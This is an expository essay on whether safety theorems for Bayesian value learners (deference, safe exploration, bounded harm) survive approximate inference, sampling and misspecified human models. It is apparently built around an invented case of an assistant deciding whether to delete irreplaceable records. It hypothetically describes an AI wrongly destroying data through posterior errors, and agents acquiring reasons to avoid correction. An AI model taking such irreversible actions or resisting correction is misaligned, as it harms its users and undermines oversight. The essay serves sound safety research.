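# Safety guarantees for Bayesian value learning under approximate inference

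## Bayesian value learners and the safety results proved about them

A Bayesian value learner is an artificial agent that treats what people want as unknown. It starts with a set of hypotheses, each a complete account of what people might value or how the world might work, and gives each one a probability. It revises those probabilities as it watches people act, and it chooses the action that does best on average across the hypotheses, weighted by their probabilities. The usual design gives an agent a fixed objective, so the agent has no reason to stop when somebody has written the objective badly. AI alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers and users intend, took up Bayesian value learning because an agent that is unsure of its objective may have a reason to ask, wait or hold back.

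Several theorems make that intuition precise. Nearly all of them describe an exact agent, which computes its probabilities without error and plans perfectly. No large system can do either, so whether a theorem applies to a real agent depends on what the theorem requires and how far the agent's computation falls short of it.

### The decision problem

A Markov decision process is a planning problem with states, actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and a reward function that scores the results. In value learning, the agent does not know the reward function. The symbol $\theta$ denotes one hypothesis about it. The agent never observes $\theta$ directly, only behaviour that depends on it, such as a choice, a correction or an instruction.

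Learning about $\theta$ takes two ingredients. The prior $P(\theta)$ is the probability of each hypothesis before any evidence. The likelihood $P(h \mid \theta)$ is the probability of the observed history $h$ if $\theta$ were true. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior:

$$P(\theta \mid h) = \frac{P(\theta)\,P(h \mid \theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} P(\theta')\,P(h \mid \theta')}$$

The likelihood contains all the assumptions about how people act on their values. A common choice treats people as noisily rational, meaning that the probability of an action rises exponentially with its value to the person, so worse mistakes are rarer. If that model of people is wrong, the posterior will be wrong too, even if the agent computes it exactly.

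A small invented case shows the rule at work. A software assistant is considering whether to delete a folder of old files. Under hypothesis A the files are junk, and deleting them is worth +1. Under hypothesis B the folder holds the only copy of irreplaceable records, and deleting it is worth −1000. Doing nothing is worth 0. The assistant starts with a probability of 0.01 on B. It then sees the owner throw away one file from the folder, which the owner would do with probability 0.9 under A and 0.18 under B. The posterior probability of B is

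$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.18}{0.01 \times 0.18 + 0.99 \times 0.9} \approx 0.002.$$

Hypothesis A now has a probability of 0.998. Deletion still has a negative expected value, $0.998 \times 1 - 0.002 \times 1000 = -1.002$, and it stays negative until the probability of B drops below 1 in 1001.

The agent need not decide at once, however. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every history the agent might face, including histories that contain evidence it has yet to see. The Bayes-optimal policy is the one with the highest expected value under the agent's current beliefs:

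$$\pi^{*} = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_{\theta} P(\theta \mid h)\, V_{\theta}^{\pi}(h)$$

Here $V_{\theta}^{\pi}(h)$ is the expected total reward that policy $\pi$ would earn from this point on if $\theta$ were true. Suppose the assistant can watch the owner for one more day without losing any reward, and that the owner's actions that day are independent of the first observation given the hypothesis. The policy "watch, then delete the folder only if the owner throws away another file" has value $0.998 \times 0.9 \times 1 - 0.002 \times 0.18 \times 1000 = 0.538$, which is higher than the value of deleting now or of never acting. The improvement over the best immediate choice is the value of information. This is planning over beliefs, because the agent has to work out how its posterior would change along each path.

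Some of the theorems concern agents that are uncertain about the world rather than about the reward function. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) study an agent that receives its rewards directly but does not know how the world works. The agent uses Bayes' rule to update its beliefs over world-models instead of reward functions, and the same question arises about how approximation affects the result.

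### Two early formal versions

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, modelled value learning as a game between a human and a robot. Both players receive the human's reward as their payoff, but only the human knows the parameter $\theta$ that determines it. At each step, both see the state, act, and see each other's action. The name comes from inverse reinforcement learning, the older problem of inferring a reward function from behaviour, assuming the person acts as if no robot were there. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the robot's posterior over $\theta$. The robot can therefore discard the history once it has the posterior, but an error in the posterior then damages everything the robot has learned.

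Their example involves office supplies. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1-\theta$, with $\theta$ between 0 and 1. The human makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the robot starts with a uniform prior, sees two staples, and takes them as a sign that $\theta$ lies below one third. Its posterior is then uniform between 0 and 1/3. Because it will learn nothing further, its best plan is to act on the average value, 1/6, and make 90 staples. At $\theta = 0.49$, two staples are worth 1.02 to the human and one of each is worth 1, so a person acting for immediate reward would make staples. A robot expecting such a person would respond with 90 staples, worth 45.9 at her true $\theta$. If she makes one of each instead, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.02 to gain 4.1. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that in the optimal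 equilibrium the human makes one of each whenever $\theta$ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, whereas a person who ignored the robot would do so only at exactly 0.5. People who know that a robot is learning from them have a reason to teach it, and a robot whose likelihood leaves this out will misinterpret their actions.

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treated a reward function that an engineer has written down as one more piece of evidence about what the engineer wants. Engineers test their reward functions in particular environments, so a written reward shows which behaviour was good there and little about anywhere else. In symbols, the probability that an engineer with true reward weights $w^*$ writes down the weights $\tilde w$ for a training environment $\tilde M$ is

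$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\!\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}\!\left[w^{*\top}\phi(\xi) \,\middle|\, \xi \sim \pi(\xi \mid \tilde w, \tilde M)\right]\right)$$

where $\phi(\xi)$ records the features that the robot meets along a path $\xi$, $\pi$ gives the paths it would take under the written reward, and $\beta$ measures how good the engineer is at the job. The test case was Lavaland, a grid of dirt, grass and target squares. The engineer's training map had no lava and the test maps were 5% lava. Every weight on lava, from neutral to disastrous, produces the same behaviour on the training map, so the posterior leaves all of them open.

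If the robot can learn nothing more and maximizes expected reward under that posterior, it behaves exactly as it would if the average reward function were certain, so the posterior's spread has no effect. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had the robot sample reward functions from the posterior and choose the path with the highest worst-case score across those samples. A robot that took the written reward literally crossed the lava far more often than one that inferred a posterior and planned for the worst case. Both did worse when the reward depended on a terrain classifier that sometimes mistook lava for the target. The paper acknowledges that the cautious robot would also avoid unexpected benefits, such as a pot of gold.

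### What the theorems guarantee, and for how long

Later theorems about Bayesian agents offer three kinds of protection: deference to humans, safe exploration, and bounded harm. *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) showed that an agent that is uncertain about the value of its actions has an incentive to seek human supervision. The off-switch game applies this idea to an agent that a human can shut down. Results on safe exploration deal with traps, which are states from which the agent or the people it serves cannot recover. Some of these results cover agents that weigh what an untried action would teach them against the chance that it leads into a trap. Others cover agents that leave such choices to a mentor, meaning a trusted human or policy. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) uses the posterior to bound the probability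 that an action does harm.

These protections also differ in when they begin. A lifelong guarantee covers every step the agent takes, while an asymptotic guarantee describes its behaviour as the number of steps goes to infinity. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) gives an asymptotic argument for an agent that works on tasks for an operator in a sealed room. Under an assumption about its world-models, the agent in the limit becomes indifferent to gaining power outside the room. The result does not bound how many steps this takes, so an agent could satisfy it and still behave dangerously for its first million steps. A single trap in that period would make the limit irrelevant to the people concerned.

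In a post called *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe*, Michael Cohen argues that nobody can prove the stronger guarantee, that an agent will be safe for its whole life with probability 1. Even if an agent learns human values correctly, some sequence of observations would presumably convince it that people were better off dead. Cosmic rays can flip bits in a computer's memory, and there is a tiny but positive probability that they will write exactly that sequence. The asymptotic claim still holds, because over a long enough run the rate of flipped bits settles at a low level that a competent learner can allow for.

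Readers replied that the title claimed too much. One pointed to finite-time "probably approximately correct" bounds, under which the agent is within $\epsilon$ of optimal by time $T$, except with a small probability that shrinks as $T$ grows. The same commenter expected such results for Markov decision processes but doubted that they extend to general environments. Another described delegative reinforcement learning, in which the agent can pass any decision to an advisor. If the advisor never falls into a trap and always has at least a small chance of choosing the best action, the agent's regret, its shortfall against the best possible policy, is provably bounded in finite Markov decision processes. A proposed extension assumes that the advisor never strays too far from the optimal path to return. A critic objected that this is usually impossible in the real world. The reply was that most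 actions that look reasonable do no important and irreversible damage, so the assumption holds approximately. Much of the disagreement is about that empirical question, which no theorem settles.

Cohen and Hutter later proved a guarantee that covers the agent's whole life with a probability close to 1, which the cosmic-ray argument does not forbid. Their agent ranks its world-models by posterior probability, keeps the top ones until they cover more than a fraction $\beta$ of the total, and plans for the worst of those it has kept. Let $E$ be any event that has never happened, such as a particular catastrophe, subject to a limit on how hard $E$ is to detect by computation. The probability that the agent never causes $E$ for the first time by its own choice is at least

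$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w(\mu)}$$

where $w(\mu)$ is the prior probability of the true world-model. The constant $c_E$ compares that with the prior probability of a near-copy of the true model, identical except that all reward ends once $E$ occurs. The proof works by keeping this near-copy among the models that the agent plans for.

In a hypothetical case where the true model starts with a probability of one in a million and $c_E$ is one tenth, holding the failure probability to 1% requires $1-\beta$ to be $10^{-9}$, so the agent has to take account of all but a billionth of its posterior. Cohen and Hutter point out that a long initial period under the mentor's control would raise the probability of the true model and ease this requirement. Their other main result, that the agent comes to do at least as well as the mentor, holds only in the limit. They also note that traps rule out regret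 bounds in general environments, because an agent that cannot tell which of two doors hides the trap has no way to match one that knows.

Both the formula and the proof assume that the agent computes without error. Approximate inference violates this assumption at every step, whereas cosmic rays do so only very rarely.

### Why no large system can run the exact agent

The classic hardness results concern belief networks, which are diagrams of uncertain quantities with arrows showing which depend on which. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in arbitrary belief networks is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a generally fast method for it. *A combination of exact algorithms for inference on Bayesian belief networks* states that the computation required grows exponentially with the size of the network in the worst case, but that some classes of network need much less. Dagum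 and Luby (1997) report in *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference* that approximating a single conditional probability is also NP-hard, even with one piece of evidence, in networks that may contain conditional probabilities arbitrarily close to 0. A designer who wants to represent rare disasters will probably need such probabilities, so this result is relevant to safety. These are worst-case results, though, and a particular value learner may face an easier problem.

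The size of the hypothesis space adds to the computation. Most of the theorems require the truth, or something close to it, to be among the agent's hypotheses, so a designer who does not know the truth has to include a great many of them. Cohen and colleagues suggest the set of all computable functions as an example, and they call the resulting agent "extremely intractable", since it would have to simulate the entire world and many alternatives to it. Even a modest model of human values can produce a large hypothesis space. With 50 features, the number used in the harder Lavaland tests, and ten possible weights for each, there are $10^{50}$ reward functions to score.

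Each score takes a lot of computation, because predicting what a person would do under a given hypothesis means solving a planning problem for that hypothesis. Inverse reward design also has to normalize its likelihood over every reward function the engineer might have written, and each term in that sum requires its own plan. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues called this computation intractable for any large set of reward functions and approximated it from the start. A follow-up, *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), assumes only that there is a prior and that the posterior can feasibly be approximated.

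Even an agent with a perfect posterior would still have to plan. The cooperative game reduces to a partially observed Markov decision process, in which part of the state is hidden, but the planner has to choose what the human would do under every possible $\theta$. With five human actions and ten reward functions, there are $5^{10}$, or nearly ten million, ways to assign an action to each reward function at each step. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used the fact that the human already knows $\theta$ to reduce the complexity by an exponential factor without losing optimality. They could then solve larger games than before, though still far smaller than anything a general-purpose assistant would face. Hadfield-Menell said on Daniel Filan's AXRP podcast, as he was finishing his doctorate,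 that the inference methods then available couldn't track the kinds of uncertainty that truly advanced systems would need to track. He saw assistance games, the family that includes the cooperative game, mainly as a tool for analysis.

Engineers can get round the obstacle in three ways. First, they can draw a limited number of hypotheses from the posterior and use them in place of the whole. Sampling is sometimes easier than computing probabilities. Princeton LIPS's *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* notes that, under reasonable assumptions, some distributions are quick to sample from although nobody can compute their probabilities efficiently. Second, they can use variational methods, which fit a simpler, more convenient distribution as closely as possible to the posterior. Third, they can limit the planning by looking only a few steps ahead or searching only some of the possible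 policies. In the formula for the Bayes-optimal policy, samples and fitted distributions replace the weights $P(\theta \mid h)$, while limited planning replaces the maximization over $\pi$. For the assistant with the folder of old files, altered weights can lose the 0.002, and a shortened plan can miss the option of watching for another day.

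## What a proof needs from the posterior and how much error it tolerates

A theorem about an exact agent rarely uses everything that exact inference provides. To judge whether it extends to an approximate agent, a reader can list each point where the proof relies on the posterior or the planner. For value learners, the proof usually needs only some of four requirements.

### Four requirements

Most proofs need each expected value to be accurate to within half the gap between the best option and the next best. Suppose a proof shows that an agent will ask a human before acting because asking is better by 5 units. The agent will still ask if each of its estimates is wrong by less than 2.5. Errors of that size could reverse the choice if asking were better by only 1 unit.

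Some proofs need the true hypothesis never to lose nearly all its weight. Cohen and Hutter's lifelong guarantee, for example, depends on the near-copy of the true world-model keeping its weight. Exact updating makes such a loss unlikely when the true hypothesis generates the data, but approximate updating lacks this protection, and a sampler can miss a hypothesis entirely. The loss can also be permanent, because Bayes' rule multiplies the old weight by the likelihood, and no later evidence can raise a weight of zero.

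Proofs about learning often use the fact that, under Bayes' rule, an agent's belief today equals the average of its possible beliefs tomorrow, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is. The assistant with the folder of old files gives a probability of 0.002 to hypothesis B, under which the records are irreplaceable. If it watches for another day, it thinks there is a 0.8986 probability that it will see the owner throw away a second file, which would lower the probability of B to 0.0004. It gives the remaining 0.1014 to not seeing this, which would raise the probability of B to 0.0162. The weighted average of these two possible values is 0.002, the same as its current belief.

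This equality is why free information is worth having. The value of the best available action, as a function of the agent's belief, is the maximum of several straight lines, so it is convex. Its average over tomorrow's beliefs is therefore at least as high as its value at today's belief, which is the average of tomorrow's beliefs. If the assistant rounds every probability below 0.001 to zero, its average belief in B tomorrow is 0.0016, so it can predict that rounding alone will make it more confident. It values watching first at 0.899 instead of the correct 0.538, because it expects to see no risk in deleting the folder afterwards. Errors in the other direction could make an agent expect free evidence to leave it worse off, which would give it a reason to avoid being corrected.

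Finally, a proof may assume that the agent plans optimally given its beliefs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that a robot needs only the current state and its posterior, but their result concerns an optimal pair of policies. It therefore does not cover a robot with a weak planner, even if the robot's posterior is perfect.

An agent can meet one requirement and fail another. If the assistant gives B a probability of zero now and always will, its current belief exactly matches the average of its future beliefs, but it will still delete the records.

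### How far an error can move a decision

Let $p$ be the posterior, $q$ the approximate posterior and $V(\theta)$ the value of an action under hypothesis $\theta$. The total variation distance $\delta$ between $p$ and $q$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any one event. That event consists of all the hypotheses to which $q$ gives too much weight, and because both distributions sum to 1, the other hypotheses together have too little weight by the same amount. Replacing $p$ with $q$ therefore means moving a total probability of $\delta$ from some hypotheses to others. Moving a small amount of probability from $\theta$ to $\theta'$ changes the expected value by that amount times $V(\theta') - V(\theta)$, and this difference cannot exceed the range $R = \max V - \min V$. Hence

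$$\left|\,\mathbb{E}_q[V] - \mathbb{E}_p[V]\,\right| \le R\,\delta.$$

The same bound applies to the difference in value between two actions. If the exact agent prefers one action by a margin $m$, and this difference has range $R$ across the hypotheses, the approximate agent makes the same choice whenever $\delta < m/R$.

Suppose the probability of B in the folder case is exactly 0.002. Deleting then has an expected value of −1.002, so the exact agent refrains. If the approximation gives B zero probability, the expected value becomes +1 and the agent deletes, even though the total variation distance is only 0.002. With a range of 1001, the bound allows an error of 2.002, which equals the actual change, so no bound based only on $R$ and $\delta$ can be tighter. The decision changes once the probability of B falls below the break-even value of 1/1001, about half its exact value.

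Engineers often measure approximation error by KL divergence instead, which is $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_\theta q(\theta)\log\frac{q(\theta)}{p(\theta)}$ in one order and swaps $p$ and $q$ in the other. With natural logarithms, the folder case gives these values:

| Weight on B in $q$ | Expected value of deleting | Choice | Total variation distance | KL($q$‖$p$) | KL($p$‖$q$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
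| 0.01 | −9.01 | refrain | 0.008 | 0.0081 | 0.0048 |
| 0.002 (exact) | −1.002 | refrain | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.0015 | −0.50 | refrain | 0.0005 | 0.00007 | 0.00008 |
| 0.0005 | +0.50 | delete | 0.0015 | 0.0008 | 0.0013 |
| 0 | +1 | delete | 0.002 | 0.0020 | infinite |

The approximation that puts 0.01 on B has the largest total variation distance in the table, but it is harmless because it errs towards caution. None of these measures reflects whether an error makes the agent more or less cautious. When the approximation drops B, $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ is about 0.002 and $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ is infinite, since $p$ gives some weight to a hypothesis that $q$ rules out. It therefore matters which of the two a variational method minimizes. Keeping both finite does not guarantee that the folder is safe, because the agent with 0.0005 on B also deletes it.

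A small KL divergence guarantees a small total variation distance $\delta$, but the bound on $\delta$ shrinks only as the square root of the divergence. Pinsker's inequality states that $2\delta^2 \le \mathrm{KL}$, so using it to certify that $\delta$ is below 0.001 requires a KL divergence below about two millionths. *On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems* (Sprungk, 2019) uses this inequality, among other tools, to study how posteriors respond to errors.

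Planning error adds to the loss from approximating the posterior. Suppose the planner finds a policy whose value under $q$ is within $\varepsilon$ of the best, and let $R$ be the widest range of any policy's value. The agent may overrate its chosen policy and underrate the best one by up to $R\delta$ each, so the chosen policy's true expected value is at most $2R\delta + \varepsilon$ below the best policy's. $R$ grows with the agent's horizon. With rewards between 0 and 1 at each step, it can reach 100 at a discount factor of 0.99 and 1000 at 0.999, so an agent that looks further ahead may need a more accurate posterior for the same guarantee.

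Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent can require even greater accuracy. If, hypothetically, it had to account for all but a billionth of its posterior mass, an approximation with a total variation distance of one millionth could omit a thousand times the mass the agent may safely ignore.

### Reading an approximate posterior as the exact posterior of another agent

At any single moment, an approximate posterior $q$ is usually the exact posterior of an agent with a different prior. To construct that prior, give each hypothesis a weight proportional to $q(\theta)/L(\theta)$, where $L(\theta)$ is the likelihood of the history so far. Updating on the history multiplies by $L(\theta)$, which gives $q$ after normalization. For a finite set of hypotheses, this works as long as every hypothesis with positive weight in $q$ could have produced the history. An assistant that ends up with 0.0005 on B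 instead of 0.002 has the same beliefs as one that started with about 0.0025 on B instead of 0.01 and updated exactly. One can also keep the prior and change the likelihood, which means changing the model of how people behave.

If this reading holds, theorems about exact agents apply again, with the new prior in place of the old one. A guarantee that depends on the prior weight of the true hypothesis becomes weaker if that weight has fallen. If the assistant has dropped B and B is true, the weight is zero and the guarantee is vacuous.

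A guarantee over time needs one prior and one model that fit every history. Some set of probabilities for tomorrow's observations must make today's belief the average of tomorrow's possible beliefs, and the agent must plan with those same probabilities. The assistant that rounds small numbers will give B a weight of 0 tomorrow if the owner discards a second file, and 0.0162 otherwise. These average to today's 0.002 if the chance of a second discarded file is 0.876, so an exact agent with a slightly different model of the owner could have the same beliefs about B. But the assistant plans with a chance of 0.899, and no exact agent would combine that chance with those beliefs. If an approximation lowers the weight of B whatever the owner does, no probabilities can make tomorrow's average equal today's belief.

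If an agent saves compute by using a shorter planning horizon or simplified dynamics to predict what people would do under each hypothesis, and does everything else exactly, it is doing exact inference with a slightly different model of the person. Research on misspecified models then shows what to expect.

### Bayesian brittleness

*On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* (Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan, 2013) proves that a small change to the prior or the model can completely change the conclusions. In its example, a statistician estimates the mean of an unknown distribution between 0 and 1 from a single observation at 1/2, recorded very precisely. The first model has a parameter $\theta$, with a uniform prior, that shifts the distribution towards 0 when it is low and towards 1 when it is high. Its posterior estimate of the mean is 1/2. The second model is almost identical, but whenever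 $\theta$ is below 0.999 it cuts the density by a factor of a billion inside a narrow gap around 1/2. Narrowing the gap can make the total variation distance between the models as small as one likes. The observation falls in the gap, where it is nearly impossible under the second model unless $\theta$ is at least 0.999, so that model's posterior estimate of the mean is close to 1.

Their general theorem covers most models with continuous outcomes. For any tolerance, however small, once the measurements are fine enough, the priors within that tolerance produce posterior estimates across the entire range of values that the original model allows, and more data does not help. Owhadi and colleagues connect this sensitivity to learning. If every distribution under consideration gives the data the same probability, the posterior equals the prior, so the method is perfectly stable and learns nothing.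 In one numerical case, the highest estimate compatible with the assumptions is 0.5 before any data arrive. It rises to 0.8 if the probability that the distributions give the data may differ from a reference by a factor of 2, and to 0.99 with a factor of 10.

One objection is that these priors look unrealistic and that an adversary built them after seeing the data. Owhadi and colleagues answer that analyzing sensitivity to the prior always involves finding the worst case given the data. They regard the strange priors as directions of instability, which multiply as the data and the complexity of the system grow. According to *Brittleness of Bayesian inference and new Selberg formulas* (2013), the effect does not seem to come mainly from the Bayesian method. Bayesian inference is robust when there are finitely many possible outcomes. For example, suppose a bag holds 101 fair coins and one that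 always lands heads. If a coin drawn from it lands heads ten times in a row, the probability that it is the unfair one is about 0.91. Miscounting the coins as 100, or overlooking a slight bias in the fair ones, barely changes that probability.

Sprungk gives the most useful reply, a bound on how much an error in the prior can grow. If no likelihood exceeds 1, then

$$\delta_{\text{posterior}} \le \frac{2}{Z}\,\delta_{\text{prior}},$$

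where $Z$ is the average likelihood of the data under the prior. A similar bound limits the effect of errors in the log-likelihood. This is compatible with brittleness because the two results count different changes as small. Cutting a density by a factor of a billion at the observed point shifts the log-likelihood there by about 20.7. That is a large change by Sprungk's measure, even if the gap is so narrow that the total variation distance hardly registers it.

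With a finite set of hypotheses, we can scale the likelihoods so that the best-fitting hypothesis has likelihood 1. $Z$ is then at least that hypothesis's prior weight. If this weight is one in a million, the multiplier can be as large as two million, and a prior error of one billionth could become a posterior error of 0.002, the same size as the error that made the assistant delete the folder.

More data can amplify a small error in the prior. Sprungk considers two priors that differ only in that one excludes a tiny region around the truth. The total variation distance between the priors can be arbitrarily small, but as data accumulate, their posteriors concentrate on different values and the distance between the posteriors approaches 1. The familiar result that the data eventually outweigh the prior holds only if the prior includes the truth.

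The problem is worse for an agent that uses each approximate posterior as the prior for its next update. Owhadi and colleagues raise this concern about repeated climate prediction with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a widely used family of sampling methods. They conclude that even strong convergence in total variation would not ensure stability. Controlling the error in KL divergence would secure one form of robustness, but the sampler would then have to converge in KL divergence, which is a stronger requirement. Sprungk's multiplier is never below 2, so chaining his bound over twenty updates multiplies the bound on an early error by more than a million. Real errors often shrink as evidence comes in, but we cannot use the bound to show that they have. Brittleness does not imply that an approximation algorithm will produce the worst case, but it does mean that a small total variation error in the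 model or the prior is not, by itself, evidence that the agent's later conclusions are sound.

### Slightly wrong models of people

For value learning, the most important model is the one that connects people's values to their behaviour. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied how errors in that model affect the inferred reward. Their negative result covers any decision problem with continuous actions. For any assumed model of the person and any set of demonstrations, there is a true behaviour that is arbitrarily close to the assumed one in KL divergence in every state, yet makes the squared error in the reward parameters exceed half its maximum. The construction changes the person's behaviour only at the observed actions, much like the gap in the brittleness example.

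Hong and colleagues' positive result needs an extra assumption called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if raising a reward parameter makes an action less attractive, raising it further must never make that action attractive again. Under this assumption, the expected squared error in the reward is at most $2/c$ times the average KL divergence between the true and assumed behaviour, where $c$ measures the strength of the assumption. They found that simple navigation problems can violate it. They also show that when a person misjudges how the world works, the divergence is at most $2|\mathcal{A}|R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)^2$ times the size of the misjudgment, where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions, $R_{\max}$ the largest reward and $\gamma$ the discount factor. With five actions, rewards up to 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, this bound on the divergence is 1000 times the misjudgment, and the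 bound on the reward error multiplies that by a further $2/c$.

The experiments were encouraging. In small grid worlds with simulated people who underestimated how often they would slip off course, or who cared too much about immediate reward, the error in the inferred reward grew smoothly with the error in the assumed model of the person. Hong and colleagues also trained a policy to imitate ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, then moved the assumed model step by step from near-optimal play towards that policy. The inferred reward improved as the model did. All this work estimates a single best-fitting reward, whereas a Bayesian value learner keeps a posterior, which would show some of the uncertainty early on. But with enough data, a posterior that contains no correct hypothesis generally settles on the hypothesis closest to the truth in KL divergence, and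 the agent can become confident in a wrong answer.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object to the way Hong and colleagues measure reward error. If any reward function and its negative are both multiplied by a tiny number, their parameters become almost equal, yet they still rank every pair of policies in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate also point out that several reward functions usually fit the data equally well, and that nobody has shown how often strong log-concavity holds. They use a distance that runs from 0 to 1 and equals 0 only when two reward functions rank all policies the same way. By this measure, the standard models of behaviour cannot guarantee an error below 0.5 if the assumed discount factor or the assumed dynamics are wrong by any amount.

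To explain the result for discounting, let $\Phi(s)$ be any function of the state. For a person with discount factor $\gamma_1$, adding $\gamma_1\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from state $s$ to $s'$ does not change behaviour, so an observer cannot tell from behaviour whether this term is present. An observer who assumes $\gamma_2$ instead treats $\gamma_2\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ as the term that leaves behaviour unchanged. The two terms differ by $(\gamma_1 - \gamma_2)\Phi(s')$, which is a real reward for reaching certain states. If the discount factors differ at all, a large enough $\Phi$ makes this difference dominate the original reward.

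These are worst cases over all possible reward functions. Skalse and Abate note that restricting the set might remove the troublesome pairs, provided the set still contains the true reward. Some errors are also harmless. Their earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), showed that misjudging the amount of noise in a noisily rational person's choices does not change the inferred ranking of policies. But in simulations, *Human irrationality* (2021) found that assuming the wrong type of irrationality did much more damage than the irrationality itself. For example, a short-sighted person may walk to a poor reward because a better one is too far off to notice, and a robot that assumes noisy rationality will conclude that the two are about equally good. An agent that shortens the planning problem inside its likelihood makes the opposite mistake of treating a person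 who looks ahead as short-sighted.

### Cohen's argument that results carry over

Michael Cohen, in the discussion of the post *irl in general environments*, gives a general reason to expect results about exact Bayesian agents to carry over to approximate ones. He claims that an agent is competent to the extent that its world-model approaches the truth, and that it needs an accuracy, in KL divergence, of the same order as a typical human's. A Bayesian agent with a large enough set of hypotheses also approaches the truth, so he concludes that any competent agent's world-model must be close to the exact agent's. An idea that is unsafe in an exact agent will therefore be unsafe by default in a competent system that uses it. Cohen allows an exception if a little confusion about the future would make the agent much less inclined towards dangerous plans. He also expects an idea that still has value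 in an exact agent to be relatively likely to work similarly well in tractable approximations.

A critic in that discussion expected the systems people actually build to look nothing like an idealized Bayesian agent, and doubted that dividing an agent into goals, world-model and planning is the right way to analyse it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives a reason to question the claim about convergence. An agent is smaller than the world it is part of, so it cannot store an accurate, detailed model of that world, and the truth may not be among its hypotheses. Under a post by mariushobbhahn (2022), *What is the role of Bayesian ML for AI alignment/safety?*, researchers in Bayesian machine learning discussed how close real approximations get to exact inference. Sebastian Farquhar, who had begun his doctorate in the field, agreed that the existing methods had big flaws, but still thought approximate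 inference was a useful guide to processing information correctly.

Even if Cohen's premises hold, the folder case counts against the hopeful half of his argument. The exact assistant assigns probability 0.8986 to the owner throwing away a second file, and an assistant that has dropped B assigns 0.9. The KL divergence between these predictions is about 0.00001, so the two world-models are practically the same by Cohen's standard. Yet the exact assistant keeps the records, while the other destroys them. Predictive accuracy depends mostly on the hypotheses with the most weight, but the exact assistant's caution comes entirely from a hypothesis with very little.

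Owhadi and colleagues give a statistical example of the same gap. A normal distribution fitted to data can match the true mean and standard deviation but understate the probability of an outcome at least six standard deviations from the mean by a factor of up to 14 million. They call that case almost perversely extreme because a moderate amount of data would expose it, but milder cases, where the true distribution looks normal near its centre but has fat tails, are harder to detect.

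The half of the argument about failures holds up better. If an exact assistant would delete the folder because it gives B a probability of only 0.0005, an approximate assistant that drops B will delete it too. Ignoring unlikely disasters tends to make an agent bolder, so approximation seldom provides the exception that Cohen allows for. Cohen et al. (2025) apply this half of the argument in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, proving that keeping an advanced agent close, in KL divergence, to a Bayesian model of a trusted policy does not reliably control the agent's behavior. They then fine-tuned a language model by reinforcement learning and found evidence that the result is plausibly relevant in practice, although they judged the systems of the time too weak to show the exact failure.

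Safety carries over when the margin is large compared with the range of values. Suppose an action is worth +1 with probability 0.7 and −10 with probability 0.3. Its expected value is −2.3 and the range is 11, so the agent refrains as long as the total variation distance stays below 0.209. An approximation could misplace a fifth of its probability without changing that decision, compared with a thousandth in the folder case.

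## Approximating the posterior with samples

A sampling method replaces the posterior with a finite list of hypotheses, and the agent scores each action by its average value across the list. If the list is long and hypotheses appear in proportion to their posterior probabilities, that average is close to the true expected value. But a hypothesis missing from the list cannot affect the decision, however much harm it predicts. The assistant with the folder of old files should leave the folder alone because of hypothesis B, which may be missing from the list because its posterior probability is only 0.002.

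### How many draws the folder decision needs

Suppose the assistant has a perfect sampler, which produces $N$ independent draws from the exact posterior. If $k$ of them are B, the average value of deleting is $(N-1001k)/N$, so the assistant deletes whenever $N > 1001k$. With 100 or 1,000 draws, a single B is enough to stop it, so it deletes only if every draw is A, which has probability $0.998^N$.

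| Draws | B draws needed to outweigh the rest | Wrongly deletes, going by the average | Wrongly deletes, going by the worst draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 82% | 82% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 13.5% | 13.5% |
| 1,002 | 2 | 40% | 13.5% |
| 2,500 | 3 | 12.4% | 0.7% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.5% | 2 in a billion |

Adding draws can make the decision worse. At 1,002 draws, one B no longer outweighs all the other draws, so the assistant needs two to refuse, and its error rate is triple the rate at 1,000. The last column describes an assistant that plans for the worst hypothesis on its list, as the cautious robot did in Lavaland. One B always stops this assistant, but its caution depends on the length of the list. If B had a probability of 0.0005, the exact agent would delete the folder, but an assistant that planned for the worst of 10,000 draws would refuse 99.3% of the time.

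Errors also accumulate across decisions. If the assistant makes thirty such decisions, with 1,000 fresh draws for each, it takes at least one wrong action with probability 98.7%. Reusing one list of draws for all thirty lowers that probability to 13.5%, but if the list lacks B, the assistant gets all thirty wrong. Choosing one action from thirty, each with its own independent risk, is no safer than making thirty separate decisions. The probability that at least one of the risky actions looks harmless is again 98.7%, and the assistant will pick one that does.

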